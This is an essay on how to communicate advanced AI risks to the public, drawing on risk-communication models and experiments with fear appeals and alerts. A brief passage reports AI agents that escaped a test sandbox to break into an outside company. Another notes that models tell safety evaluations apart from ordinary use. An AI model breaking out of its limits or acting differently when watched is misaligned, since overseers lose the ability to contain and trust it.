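# Telling the Public About Advanced AI Risks: Preparedness Messages and Technical Safety Reports

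## What preparedness messages are and which AI risks they must explain

Risk communication is the exchange of information about a danger between those who assess it and those it may affect. Preparedness messages are the part of it that tells the public, before an emergency, what may happen and what to do. Governments issue them about floods, epidemics and nuclear accidents. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish long documents about the dangers they have tested for, and specialists read them. Few researchers have studied what a household or a small business should know about these dangers, or what either could do with the knowledge. Even the more basic question of how the public understands the gravest AI risks is new to research. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*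 (2026) describes it as an emerging area of study.

The US National Academies' *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) gives the standard definition of risk communication as an interactive process in which individuals, groups and institutions exchange information and opinion. Any single message is only part of that process. Until then, most people had used the term for one-way messages from experts to everyone else. The report also changed the test of success, so that communication succeeds if the people involved understand the issue better and feel they know enough, given the limits of available knowledge, even if they disagree with the speaker.

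### Four kinds of message

A town beside a river might receive four very different kinds of communication about the same flood risk. The council delivers a leaflet to every home with a map of the streets that flood, a list of things to keep upstairs and directions to the rest centre. The emergency services sound a siren on the night the river rises. A residents' group that wants a dam upstream puts up posters of the last flood. An engineer writes a report for the council on how much water the embankment can hold, with margins of error.

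| Kind | Flood example | Aim | Speaker | Audience | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness message | Leaflet | Let people act well before and during an emergency | Public authority | Households, schools, local firms | What to store, learn or arrange now |
| Warning | Siren | Get people to safety | Official source | Those in immediate danger | Whether to leave, and when |
| Mobilisation message | Campaign for a dam | Win support for a policy | Campaigners, parties | Voters, possible supporters | What to sign, fund or vote for |
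| Technical report | Engineer's report | Set out the evidence and its limits | Engineers, evaluators | Officials, other specialists | Which safeguards to build or require |

Disaster managers use separate terms for preparedness, which a leaflet might teach, and warnings, such as a siren. In the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), the *Preparedness* entry refers to the knowledge and capacities that governments, communities and individuals develop to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. The *Early warning system* entry sets narrower requirements for a warning: an official source has to issue it, and people must be able to act on it in time. Preparedness and warnings depend on each other, since a siren is of little use to someone who never learned what it means.

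Campaign messages about AI are easy to confuse with preparedness messages because both describe the danger to a general audience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) deals with campaign messages, which are meant to mobilise parts of the public to demand action so that politicians have support for policies that reduce AI risk. The paper argues that talk of extinction does not build such a movement. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind it, points to evidence that concern rises when communicators speak of nearer harms such as lost jobs. Someone persuaded by such a message may write to a legislator, but will not have learned what to do when card payments fail. A campaign doesn't need to teach this, but it means we can't infer much from a campaign's success about whether a preparedness message would work. Campaigners can also try to influence people without special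 justification, whereas the National Academies committee thought that public officials who go beyond informing people need one, and in strong cases should seek approval through the democratic process.

The British government explicitly separates technical risk reports from preparedness messages for the public. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers the most serious risks to the country. On the register's web page, officials address it to risk and resilience practitioners, including businesses and voluntary organisations, and direct households to a separate website called Prepare. The International AI Safety Report, in which independent experts review the science for governments, is also a technical report. According to the Australian Department of Industry's page *International AI safety report 2026*, the report is meant to support informed policymaking and makes no specific policy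 recommendations.

A publicly available document is not always written for the general public. In April 2026, British ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre published an open letter about AI and cyberattacks, which anyone could have found online. They addressed it to business leaders, as IT Security Guru reported in *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026).

A preparedness message needs a purpose as well as an audience. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review written for people who work on existential risk, gives "inform people about AI risk" as an example of a goal too vague to be useful, because it doesn't specify an audience or lead to any action. The review's improved version is to inform people so that some of them choose careers in reducing AI risk. That goal works for recruitment, but it doesn't help a writer decide what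 a leaflet for households should say.

### What the messages have to explain

These systems are general-purpose models, which developers train on vast amounts of text, images and computer code instead of writing out rules by hand. The models can answer questions, write software or summarise a contract, but even their developers cannot read their workings as they would ordinary program code. An AI agent is such a model with tools attached. Given a goal, it searches the web, writes and runs programs, and checks its own results over many steps before anyone reviews its work.

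*AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of the International AI Safety Report, notes that AI models which excel at complex work still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. Readers tend to expect a machine that can do difficult things to manage easy ones too. A message that calls AI systems powerful must therefore explain these failures as well, or it will sound false to anyone who has seen one.

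**What systems can do.** AI agents have placed in the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi's (2026) summary of the February report. A competition ranking means little to most people. The ministers put the point more usefully in their April letter, writing that new models are becoming able to do work that used to take rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software.

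**How people may misuse AI systems.** In misuse, an AI system does what its user asks, but the user intends harm, such as carrying out an attack, committing fraud or developing a weapon. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary of the 2026 report that criminals already sell AI-generated ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) in underground marketplaces.

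**How systems may act against their developers' intentions.** An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. This can arise from training, in which developers score a model's behaviour and reinforce whatever scores well. The model can learn ways of earning a high score that nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated inside a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August.

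Loss of control is the extreme form of this danger, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. ASIS International reports it as a hypothesised risk in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. If a system does something its makers did not intend, it is an accident if they notice and stop it, but loss of control if they try to stop it and fail. Public messages that use "misalignment" and "loss of control" interchangeably will either exaggerate accidents or make the extreme case sound routine.

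The International AI Safety Report instead groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* sets out. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability as well as loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. These systemic effects may be the largest, but they do not arrive as an emergency. A household cannot prepare for them as it can for a week without a bank account, so they are mainly a matter for politics and campaigns.

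### What makes AI an unusual danger to describe

Flood planners can draw on generations of past floods. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, which could rise to 8 million by 2050. Officials can also describe a bad case in some detail: a two-week river flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. AI has no comparable record, and the register's treatment of it reflects this. Officials plot sudden, or "acute", risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. They class AI, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a "chronic" risk, one that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years, and assess it by another method.

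That classification suits slow changes in the labour market better than it suits a sudden failure. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the responsible minister, answered that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes them in its own AI risk register, but he did not commit to including them in the national one (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Officials therefore do consider the possibility, but in a departmental document rather than a public leaflet.

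AI risks also change faster than public advice is usually updated. A flood leaflet from five years ago is still mostly right. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recounts that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) revises a list that scientists had agreed only a year earlier, because developers were deploying more capable autonomous agents and misuse had grown. British officials assess malicious threats over two years, instead of the five they use for accidents and natural hazards, because such threats change more quickly. Even two years is a long time for AI. Advice tied to what a particular model can do will go out of date, so messages have a better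 chance of lasting if they address consequences, for example by explaining how to check that a caller is genuine.

Experts disagree about how much of the danger is real. On biological and chemical weapons, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the report's view that substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI raises the risk in practice, because making such weapons involves practical obstacles that a knowledgeable chatbot does not remove. More tests may not settle the matter, because some models have learned to distinguish safety evaluations from ordinary use, as Fattahi notes, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it appears. The writer of a public message has to fit all this on a page. The National Academies committee recognised decades ago that a message non-experts can follow must select from the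 evidence, and that anyone who dislikes the message can then attack it as incomplete or manipulative.

Few households would recognize an AI emergency as one. They would notice that the power, water or phone had stopped working. The UK government says that AI can automate the launch of cyberattacks, making them faster and lowering the skill an attacker needs. It also says that a national power failure could set off a "domino effect" across water, communications and transport. The UK's 2026 National Risk Register includes a new scenario in which attackers plant destructive malware in a water company's control systems. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that officials put the likelihood of this scenario at 5–25% and the possible deaths at up to 200. AI could make such an attack easier, but a family without water has the same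 needs whether or not AI was involved. British officials therefore plan for consequences that many risks share.

The same reasoning applies to household advice. The British campaign of October 2026 lists cyberattacks alongside severe weather as events that can disrupt essential services, as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026). Such advice helps a lot with power cuts but much less with a scam call that uses a cloned voice to ask for money, where the victim's best protection is knowing that the voice can be fake.

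Finally, the companies that know most about the danger also sell the product, which gives readers reason for suspicion. The National Academies committee observed that those most eager to communicate about a risk often have the strongest interest in the decision, and it listed self-serving framing among the things that damage a speaker's credibility. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that the AI industry floods the discussion with potential future risks, much as tobacco executives in the 1950s met unwelcome evidence by calling for more research. His argument concerns motive, and a self-interested speaker can still be right. But if enough people share his suspicion, a developer could publish an accurate message that nobody believes.

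### The complaint that developers do not prepare the public

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, made nearly the opposite complaint in 2026. The contributor argued that AI companies talk far more about what their systems can do than about what could go wrong. In this view, when companies do discuss risks, as in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, they do so strategically, to satisfy regulators, show partners that they are accountable and stay on good terms with government. The contributor found hardly any risk communication aimed at the broader public or designed to prepare it.

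Kayser-Bril thinks the companies talk too much about future risks and the Forum author thinks they talk too little, but both may be describing the same statements, since an executive can warn of catastrophe in interviews every week without telling listeners what to do. The companies do address ordinary users in one place, the notice that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who use AI to look for health information, reports that popular products still rely largely on such generic disclaimers, whose effects are doubtful. The paper argues from earlier research that telling people about a risk does not equip them to act on it. This gives the Forum author's complaint some support, but only for wrong answers from a chatbot, which are a very different risk from a power grid failure.

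Besides better notices, the Forum author wants a new field of applied research. The post also announces a society for AI risk communication for public preparedness, reasoning that companies will take the task seriously only under outside pressure. It offers little evidence. It invites readers to ask five or more people around them what they know about growing AI capabilities and risks, which can start a conversation but is not a survey. The author is also founding an organisation to fill the gap, so the National Academies committee's remark about eager communicators also applies here.

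The complaint combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. The developers' own documents can show whom they write for. Surveys can measure how little the public knows, though that might be true even if the developers had done everything right. It also doesn't follow that developers should supply the missing messages. A flood leaflet comes from the council, and most people would think it odd to get one from the owner of the dam. The claim that preparedness messages would help is the hardest to check. The author expects public information to make later policies more likely to succeed, provided that it builds efficacy, the belief that a recommended action works and that one is able to take it, but the post contains no data on this.

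## Models of how people respond to risk information

A leaflet about AI risks could leave readers unconcerned, or frighten them without prompting them to act. Researchers have developed several models that help to explain such failures, mostly from work on natural disasters, nuclear power and health campaigns. They did not have AI in mind, so the models' predictions about AI messages still need testing.

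### Why some dangers alarm people more than others

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate activities and technologies on qualities such as how new they were and whether those exposed could control them. Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm. Slovic's overview, *Perception of risk* (1987), argues that well-meant safety policies may fail if regulators do not understand how people think about danger.

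Most of the qualities fell into two groups, or factors. The dread factor combines a lack of control with the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The unknown factor covers dangers that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Nuclear reactor accidents score high on both factors. Handguns inspire dread but are familiar, and bicycles score low on both. The factors help to explain why the public and experts rank dangers differently. In one of Slovic's comparisons, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, who judged mainly by yearly deaths, ranked it twentieth.

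On this account, people should find an AI system that escapes human control very alarming, since it would be new, hard to observe and potentially catastrophic. A chatbot that drafts emails is familiar and seems harmless. A message about "AI risk" in general leaves readers guessing which kind of system it refers to.

In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* (1998), risk communication consultant Peter Sandman puts a similar idea into a formula. Hazard is the death rate from a danger, and outrage is everything else the public counts as part of the risk. Outrage is higher when other people impose or control the danger, when it is exotic or memorable, when it seems unfair, and when the institution responsible seems untrustworthy. Hazard and outrage have no common unit, so the formula can't be used to calculate risk. It is mainly useful for choosing what kind of message to write. In *Fending Off Outrage* (2018),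 from the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA), Sandman advises alerting people when hazard is high and outrage is low, reassuring them when hazard is low and outrage is high, and helping them cope when both are high.

That choice requires an agreed estimate of the hazard, and none exists for AI. Someone who considers catastrophic AI risk to be hype will want to calm the public, and someone who expects a loss of control will want to alert it. The formula doesn't show which of them is right, and it could also encourage a company that thinks its product is safe to treat every criticism as outrage. Sandman's strategies make this harder to do in bad faith, since they include admitting past misconduct and current problems, and either sharing control or being accountable.

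Knowing what alarms people also doesn't reveal what they will do. In *The Protective Action Decision Model*, Lindell and Perry (2012) accept that dread and unfamiliarity help explain how people react to many technologies, but find it unclear how these qualities relate to how people respond to an imminent threat.

### When fear leads to action

Health campaigners have often tried to frighten people into safer behaviour, with uneven results. Earlier theories could explain why more fear produced more compliance in some studies, but not why the message backfired in others. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model to explain both results in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). The parallel processes are danger control, in which people act against the threat, and fear control, in which they try to get rid of the fear.

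*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how people judge a message in two steps. They first appraise how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they go no further. Otherwise, they appraise the efficacy of the recommended action, including their own ability to take it. Perceived threat determines how strongly they respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

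| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Predicted response | What the message needs to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Little or none | Why the danger matters to the reader, and an action that works |
| Low | High | Little or none | Why the danger matters to the reader |
| High | Low | Denial, avoidance or anger | An action that works, and how to do it |
| High | High | Protective action | Reminders of both the danger and the action |

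Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, illustrates the second row. In 1988 US officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. Tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because most assumed that their own home had less radon than average. People who thought their own home was likely to have a serious problem were more inclined to test. People could be just as indifferent to advice about AI-enabled cyberattacks, even if the precautions are easy.

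The third row describes a different failure. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, authorities in several European countries tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a French poll near two nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened. Witte argues that the authorities addressed only the threat and left out efficacy. When a message gives no advice, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs, and few have any experience of an AI emergency.

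The model also explains why making a message more frightening can help at first and then do harm. People reach what Witte calls the critical point when perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy. People who feel very capable never reach it, so they become more willing to act as the threat grows. Those who feel helpless reach it immediately. People in between will act on a moderate threat but give up if the message makes the threat seem much worse without giving them anything more to do.

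To find out which side of this point an audience is on, Witte proposed a simple measure:

discriminating value = z(perceived efficacy) − z(perceived threat)

Here z means a standardised score, which shows how far a person's answer is above or below the group's average. A positive result predicts danger control and a negative one fear control. Witte tried the measure on 40 students who had read a message about preventing AIDS. Students with positive values had more favourable attitudes to condoms but did not differ reliably from the others in their intentions to use them. Witte presents these results, and those of a second pilot with 146 students, as preliminary. Later reviews that pool many fear-appeal experiments are a better test of the model.

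The measure also can't show whether a whole town feels helpless. Standardised scores compare each person with the group, so they always average zero, and so does the discriminating value. The measure can still identify the people who feel most helpless compared with their neighbours. A council planning a leaflet would have to look at the unstandardised answers to see how helpless the town feels overall.

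Loss of control poses a more basic difficulty. Under Witte's model, a message should raise efficacy, but a household can do very little to prevent loss of control. A writer who made up a comforting task might raise perceived efficacy without making anyone safer. An honest writer would have to keep to the consequences that British officials already plan for, such as power cuts.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

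In an emergency, people usually hear several messages, compare them and ask others what they think before making up their minds. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviews more than 200 studies of warnings and how people respond to them. It describes a sequence in which people hear a warning, understand it, believe it, personalise it (accept that it applies to them), then decide what to do and respond. People also try to confirm what they have heard.

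A warning can fail at any of these stages. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, note that wind or a noisy air conditioner can drown out a siren. One person may understand a 50% chance as near certainty and another as fairly unlikely. Some people may take even "evacuate" to mean going out to the front yard. Mileti and Peek therefore recommend that a warning describe the hazard, the places at risk, what to do, how much time there is and who is speaking. If officials don't know something, they should say so plainly and still give a definite instruction. People usually repeat the sequence each time they receive new information.

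Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for the time people spend seeking confirmation of a warning, when they look for more details, see what their neighbours are doing and pass the warning on. Milling can make people more likely to follow the advice, but it delays them. If the warning is ambiguous, they may keep searching until it is too late to act. Lindell and Perry found no research on how long this mental preparation takes.

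A cyberattack could make milling harder, which is when people seek confirmation of a warning before acting on it. Telephone networks often become overloaded in ordinary disasters, and an attack might disable them altogether. Anyone able to clone a voice could also supply false confirmation. A preparedness message can reduce the delay in acting by telling people in advance where official information will appear if their phones stop working.

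The Protective Action Decision Model is similar but includes long-term preparation as well as emergencies. It begins with what people see and hear, including physical signs of danger, other people's behaviour and official warnings. People must receive, pay attention to and understand this information. They then form perceptions of the threat, the possible protective actions and the stakeholders, meaning the authorities, companies, media and other groups involved.

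People next ask, in turn, whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best and whether they need to act now. If they can't answer one of these questions, they look for more information. Practical obstacles can still stop them at the end, as when a family wants to evacuate but has no car. Few people follow these steps in exact order, and some will obey a highly credible source at once. Without such a source, each question a message leaves unanswered gives people another reason to delay. Boil-water notices, for instance, often leave out whether people should also boil water for making ice or brushing teeth.

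This model gives the threat less weight than many communicators do. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* tested it in a community near petrochemical plants, with telephone surveys of 400 residents in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. Residents' views of the protective actions and of stakeholder norms predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors during a chemical release, but their perceptions of the threat did not. The surveys measured intentions rather than behaviour, and people who live beside chemical plants may already take the danger for granted. Lindell and Perry conclude from the wider research that perceived risk usually matters but other perceptions can matter more.

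People are more likely to adopt a precaution if they think it is effective and useful for other purposes. This favours advice that also helps in a storm or power cut, especially for a danger as unfamiliar as an AI-enabled attack. Studies have found that cost and effort have only weak effects on adoption, but the precautions studied were mostly cheap, so the finding may not hold for expensive ones. Beliefs about who is responsible also affect whether people prepare. An early explanation for poor earthquake preparation in the United States was that people expected the federal government to deal with it. Many people could reasonably expect the same of AI developers.

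Unlike warnings, preparedness messages cannot set a deadline. A scientist may be able to say only that a damaging earthquake has a 67% chance of happening within 30 years, so people put off preparing. For a serious AI incident, nobody can give even that kind of estimate with much confidence.

The disaster research weakens the argument that the public should not be told because people would panic. Lindell and Perry report that panic is rare and that inappropriate responses more often come from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. Some parts of their model have extensive support, but others remain largely untested, and most studies could not check whether one factor leads to the next as the model predicts.

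### Finding out what people already believe

A message must explain the danger and the remedy, but its writer still has to choose which facts to include. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out a method for choosing them in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). A mental model is a person's set of beliefs about how something works, including what causes what.

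The researchers first draw a diagram of the experts' knowledge, with arrows from each cause to its effects and to the decisions that could change them. They then interview lay people, starting with very open questions to avoid planting ideas. They give a larger group a questionnaire to estimate how common the interviewees' beliefs are. The researchers compare these beliefs with the diagram, looking for gaps and mistakes that would change someone's decision. They write the message to address these and test drafts on new readers.

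Some people knew that radon was radioactive and wrongly concluded that it would contaminate a house permanently. They saw no point in testing because they thought nothing could be done about a bad result. More statistics on lung cancer would not have corrected that belief.

Suppose a council wants to prepare residents for a cyberattack that stops card payments. The experts' diagram might begin with attackers who use an AI system to find a weakness in a payment company's software. The company shuts down its systems, shops can't accept cards, and households without cash can't buy food or fuel. Another arrow runs from the resulting confusion to fraudsters, who ring customers using a cloned voice and claim to be from their bank.

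In this invented case, interviews show that most residents know cards can fail. Many, however, assume that cash machines would still work, so they keep no cash at home. Some think a failed payment means that their money has gone, and this fear makes a fraudster's offer to move money to a "safe account" more tempting. Few can explain how attackers get into a computer system, but that doesn't affect what they should do. The council's draft would cover cash, explain that a failed payment doesn't mean an empty account, and tell people to ring the bank on a number they already have. It needs to mention AI only in its advice about telephone calls. To test the draft, the council could ask new readers what they would do on the first morning of the attack.

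Lindell and Perry expect this kind of interview research to be most useful for new technologies, where researchers know little about what people believe. They also warn that some people have only vague beliefs about a danger, or none, and a diagram could make those beliefs look more definite than they are. For AI, the experts' diagram is also difficult to draw. Specialists could probably agree on one for a payment failure, but they would not agree on one for loss of control, and a council that used one group's diagram would treat public disagreement with that group as a mistake.

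### Why facts alone are not enough

In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), Fischhoff, who helped develop the mental models approach, described how risk communication had changed. Communicators first thought they only had to get the numbers right, then that they also had to tell people the numbers and explain them. When this didn't work well enough, they compared the danger with risks people already accepted, and tried to show that its benefits to them were worth the risk. Later they learned to treat people with respect, and finally to make them partners. Fischhoff thought the earlier stages were still necessary, since a respectful discussion based on wrong numbers would still mislead people.

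The early stages rested on the assumption that people disagree with experts mainly because they lack facts, so more facts should bring agreement. Critics call this the deficit model. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* draws on work by the sociologist Ortwin Renn to show why providing more facts often fails to bring agreement. Better information can help settle disputes about technical evidence. In other disputes, people doubt that the institutions involved are competent or honest. Disputes about values require discussion or mediation.

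AI raises all three kinds of question. Whether a model can find weaknesses in banking software is a technical question. Whether to believe its developer's tests is partly a question of trust, and whether society should accept the risk for the benefits is a question of values. A household leaflet can help with the technical question but can't settle the question of values.

Criticism of the deficit model can go too far. Disaster research shows that people often lack facts, such as which water is safe to drink or which road to take. They want those facts and use them. But it is a mistake to expect the same kind of information to win an argument about whether a dangerous technology should exist.

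### Whom people believe

Trust affects every stage after people hear a message. Mileti and Peek warn that people who suspect officials of lying, or even of holding something back, may stop believing later messages from the same source. Lindell and Perry distinguish between expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility for protecting people, and report that all three are associated with greater preparation. People might see an AI developer as highly expert but not trustworthy.

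In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He asked students how different news reports would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant, and bad news had a larger effect than good news. One reason he gave is that an accident is a definite event, whereas good management mostly means that nothing happens. He also thought people give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible. Distrust sustains itself because people avoid organisations they distrust or interpret whatever they do as unfavourably as possible.

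Later work has questioned how general this imbalance is. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Perception as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, found that it depended on how specific the news was and how dangerous people thought the industry was. An accident is usually more specific than a promise of good management, so comparing the two can exaggerate the power of bad news. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, a study of genetically modified food in Britain, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) found that people's existing attitudes influenced how much good and bad news affected their trust. A single accident might therefore do little to change the minds of a company's admirers, and its critics may discount even a good safety record.

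A company that hides an accident keeps the public's trust only until people find out, though these findings can make silence look attractive. Once caught, the company will struggle to make people believe its next warning. Mileti and Peek advise being open from the start of an emergency and having scientists, public officials and respected organisations issue warnings jointly, because people differ about whom they trust.

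## Experiments on warnings, fear and uncertainty

Witte's model predicts that a frightening message helps only people who think they can protect themselves. Psychologists have run experiments on such messages since the 1950s, and several teams have pooled the results. Other researchers have tested the wording of phone alerts, ways of expressing uncertainty and the effect of false alarms. Nearly all of this work concerns health or weather, and much of it measures people's intentions, which are easier to change than their behavior.

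### How well frightening messages work

A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm awaiting people who ignore its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis of such messages, pooled earlier results from 248 samples with 27,372 people. Each experiment showed some people a frightening message and others a milder one or none, then measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour towards the recommended action. The frightening messages worked better, with an average effect of d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

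d = (average score with the fear appeal − average score without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means 61% of the people who saw the frightening message score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Suppose a council sends 1,000 households a leaflet about storing water, and a mild version would persuade 300 of them to do it. If a frightening version had an effect of 0.29 on storing water, it would persuade about 410. That is a worthwhile gain for a leaflet, but nearly 600 households would still not store water. Even this estimate is probably too high, because the 0.29 includes changes in attitude, and in about four-fifths of the samples with a known delay, people answered on the day they saw the message. More than half of all the samples were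 made up of university students.

Raising the level of fear in a message from moderate to high doesn't seem to make it more effective. Across the 21 samples that allowed this comparison, the difference was close to zero (−0.05). The confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest harm or benefit remains possible. An average can also hide Witte's critical point, at which some readers give up while others become more willing to act.

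Messages that stressed only the severity of a danger strengthened readers' intentions but did not clearly change their behaviour. Both changed when the messages also stressed the reader's own risk. A leaflet that described a devastating cyberattack without explaining how it could affect the reader would be the weaker kind of message.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found larger effects for one-time actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21). Agreeing on a family password for checking callers is a one-time action, while staying suspicious of every call takes repeated effort. But the two figures come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

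### The dispute over efficacy

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), who are critics of fear appeals, used stricter criteria in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in every combination and measured behaviour, and six studies qualified. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that communicators should use threats only if a pilot study shows that their message raises efficacy.

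Both sides agree that efficacy helps. In the larger analysis, fear appeals with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for those without one. The two sides disagree about whether fear appeals work without such a statement. Tannenbaum and colleagues think they still do some good, and found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that threats provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective.

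The two analyses partly measure different things. A message can leave out efficacy information without making readers feel helpless, because many of them already know what to do. For example, someone who has bottles and a tap needs little help to store water. The effect of 0.21 could therefore come largely from readers who already felt able to act. The critics' design handles this problem better because it varies efficacy deliberately, but it covers only six studies. The larger analysis has far more data, though it compares dissimilar experiments and includes attitudes among its outcomes.

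Individual experiments differ on whether a threat works only when the message also gives people a sense of efficacy. Wong and Cappella tested anti-smoking messages on 555 people. A stronger threat made no difference to intentions to quit when the message gave little sense of efficacy (d = −0.01), but had a large effect when it gave a greater sense of efficacy (d = 0.81). In a much smaller experiment on tetanus vaccination, the benefit from threat was about the same with an efficacy message (d = 0.52) as without one (d = 0.59).

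*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. It separates the two beliefs that make up efficacy, which are that the recommended action works and that people are able to do it. The average effect of fear appeals on intentions and behaviour was 0.31. The effect was 0.35 for appeals that said the action works and 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people that they were able to do it made no detectable difference.

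That second result is weaker than it looks, because two-thirds of the comparisons used messages that did not mention people's ability, and only one experiment varied the two parts separately. The analysis also isn't an independent check on the 2015 one, since Albarracín worked on both and the new search added only 15 comparisons. Still, the result suggests an easy improvement for writers to try. For example, a leaflet that says "boil the water for one minute" could add that boiling kills the bacteria.

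A message's topic may also matter. About 80% of the messages Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health. The effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental topics, where one person's actions usually change little. The same is true of AI risk, so the overall average could overstate the effect of messages about it. But only 11 of the comparisons were environmental, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics.

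### Intentions and behaviour

Researchers know little about what people do after reading a frightening message, as studies of vaccination show. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, and encouraged people to look for information. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, so the other 53 can't show whether fear appeals increased uptake. In that one study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and uptake was the same either way. This single null result doesn't prove that fear appeals fail to increase vaccination.

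Research on computer security is closer to AI-enabled attacks. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment with nearly 1,500 people in five groups. A prominent, high-threat warning produced more fear and stronger intentions to take precautions than an inconspicuous, low-threat one. The effects were small, and the groups did not differ reliably in how vulnerable people felt. Because the two warnings differed in both prominence and threat, the comparison can't show which mattered more. A designer could reasonably try larger type before making a warning more threatening.

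### What a phone alert should contain

Phone alerts have less room for explanation than leaflets. When the United States introduced Wireless Emergency Alerts in 2012, they could hold only 90 characters. In *Disaster Warnings in Your Pocket*, Hamilton Bean and colleagues (2016) showed people alerts and tweets about an imaginary nuclear explosion in an American city. In focus groups and interviews, participants often found the messages confusing, hard to believe and impersonal. The messages frightened them without telling them much, the combination Witte warned against.

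In *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (2014), Michele Wood, Dennis Mileti, Jeannette Sutton and other researchers compared 90-character messages with versions of up to 1,380 characters to test whether more detail would help. They concentrated on the five details that Mileti and Peek recommend: source, hazard, place, time and guidance. The long versions generally gave people a better understanding of the danger and of what to do.

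Wood and colleagues (2018) argue in *Milling and Public Warnings* that complete messages can also shorten milling, because people have less reason to ring a neighbour if the alert has already answered their questions. This contradicts the common assumption that a shorter alert gets a faster response. However, the evidence comes from people who imagined an emergency and reported what they would think and do, without actually having to leave home or find a missing child.

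Suppose attackers have changed the chemical levels at the waterworks of Northmere, an invented town. A poor alert might read:

> Emergency alert: A cyber incident is affecting utilities in your region. Please take precautions and await further information.

A resident can't tell from this who sent the alert, whether the problem is water or electricity, or whether it affects their own street. "Take precautions" could mean anything from changing a password to leaving town. Many people would start by searching the internet or ringing someone. A better version would be:

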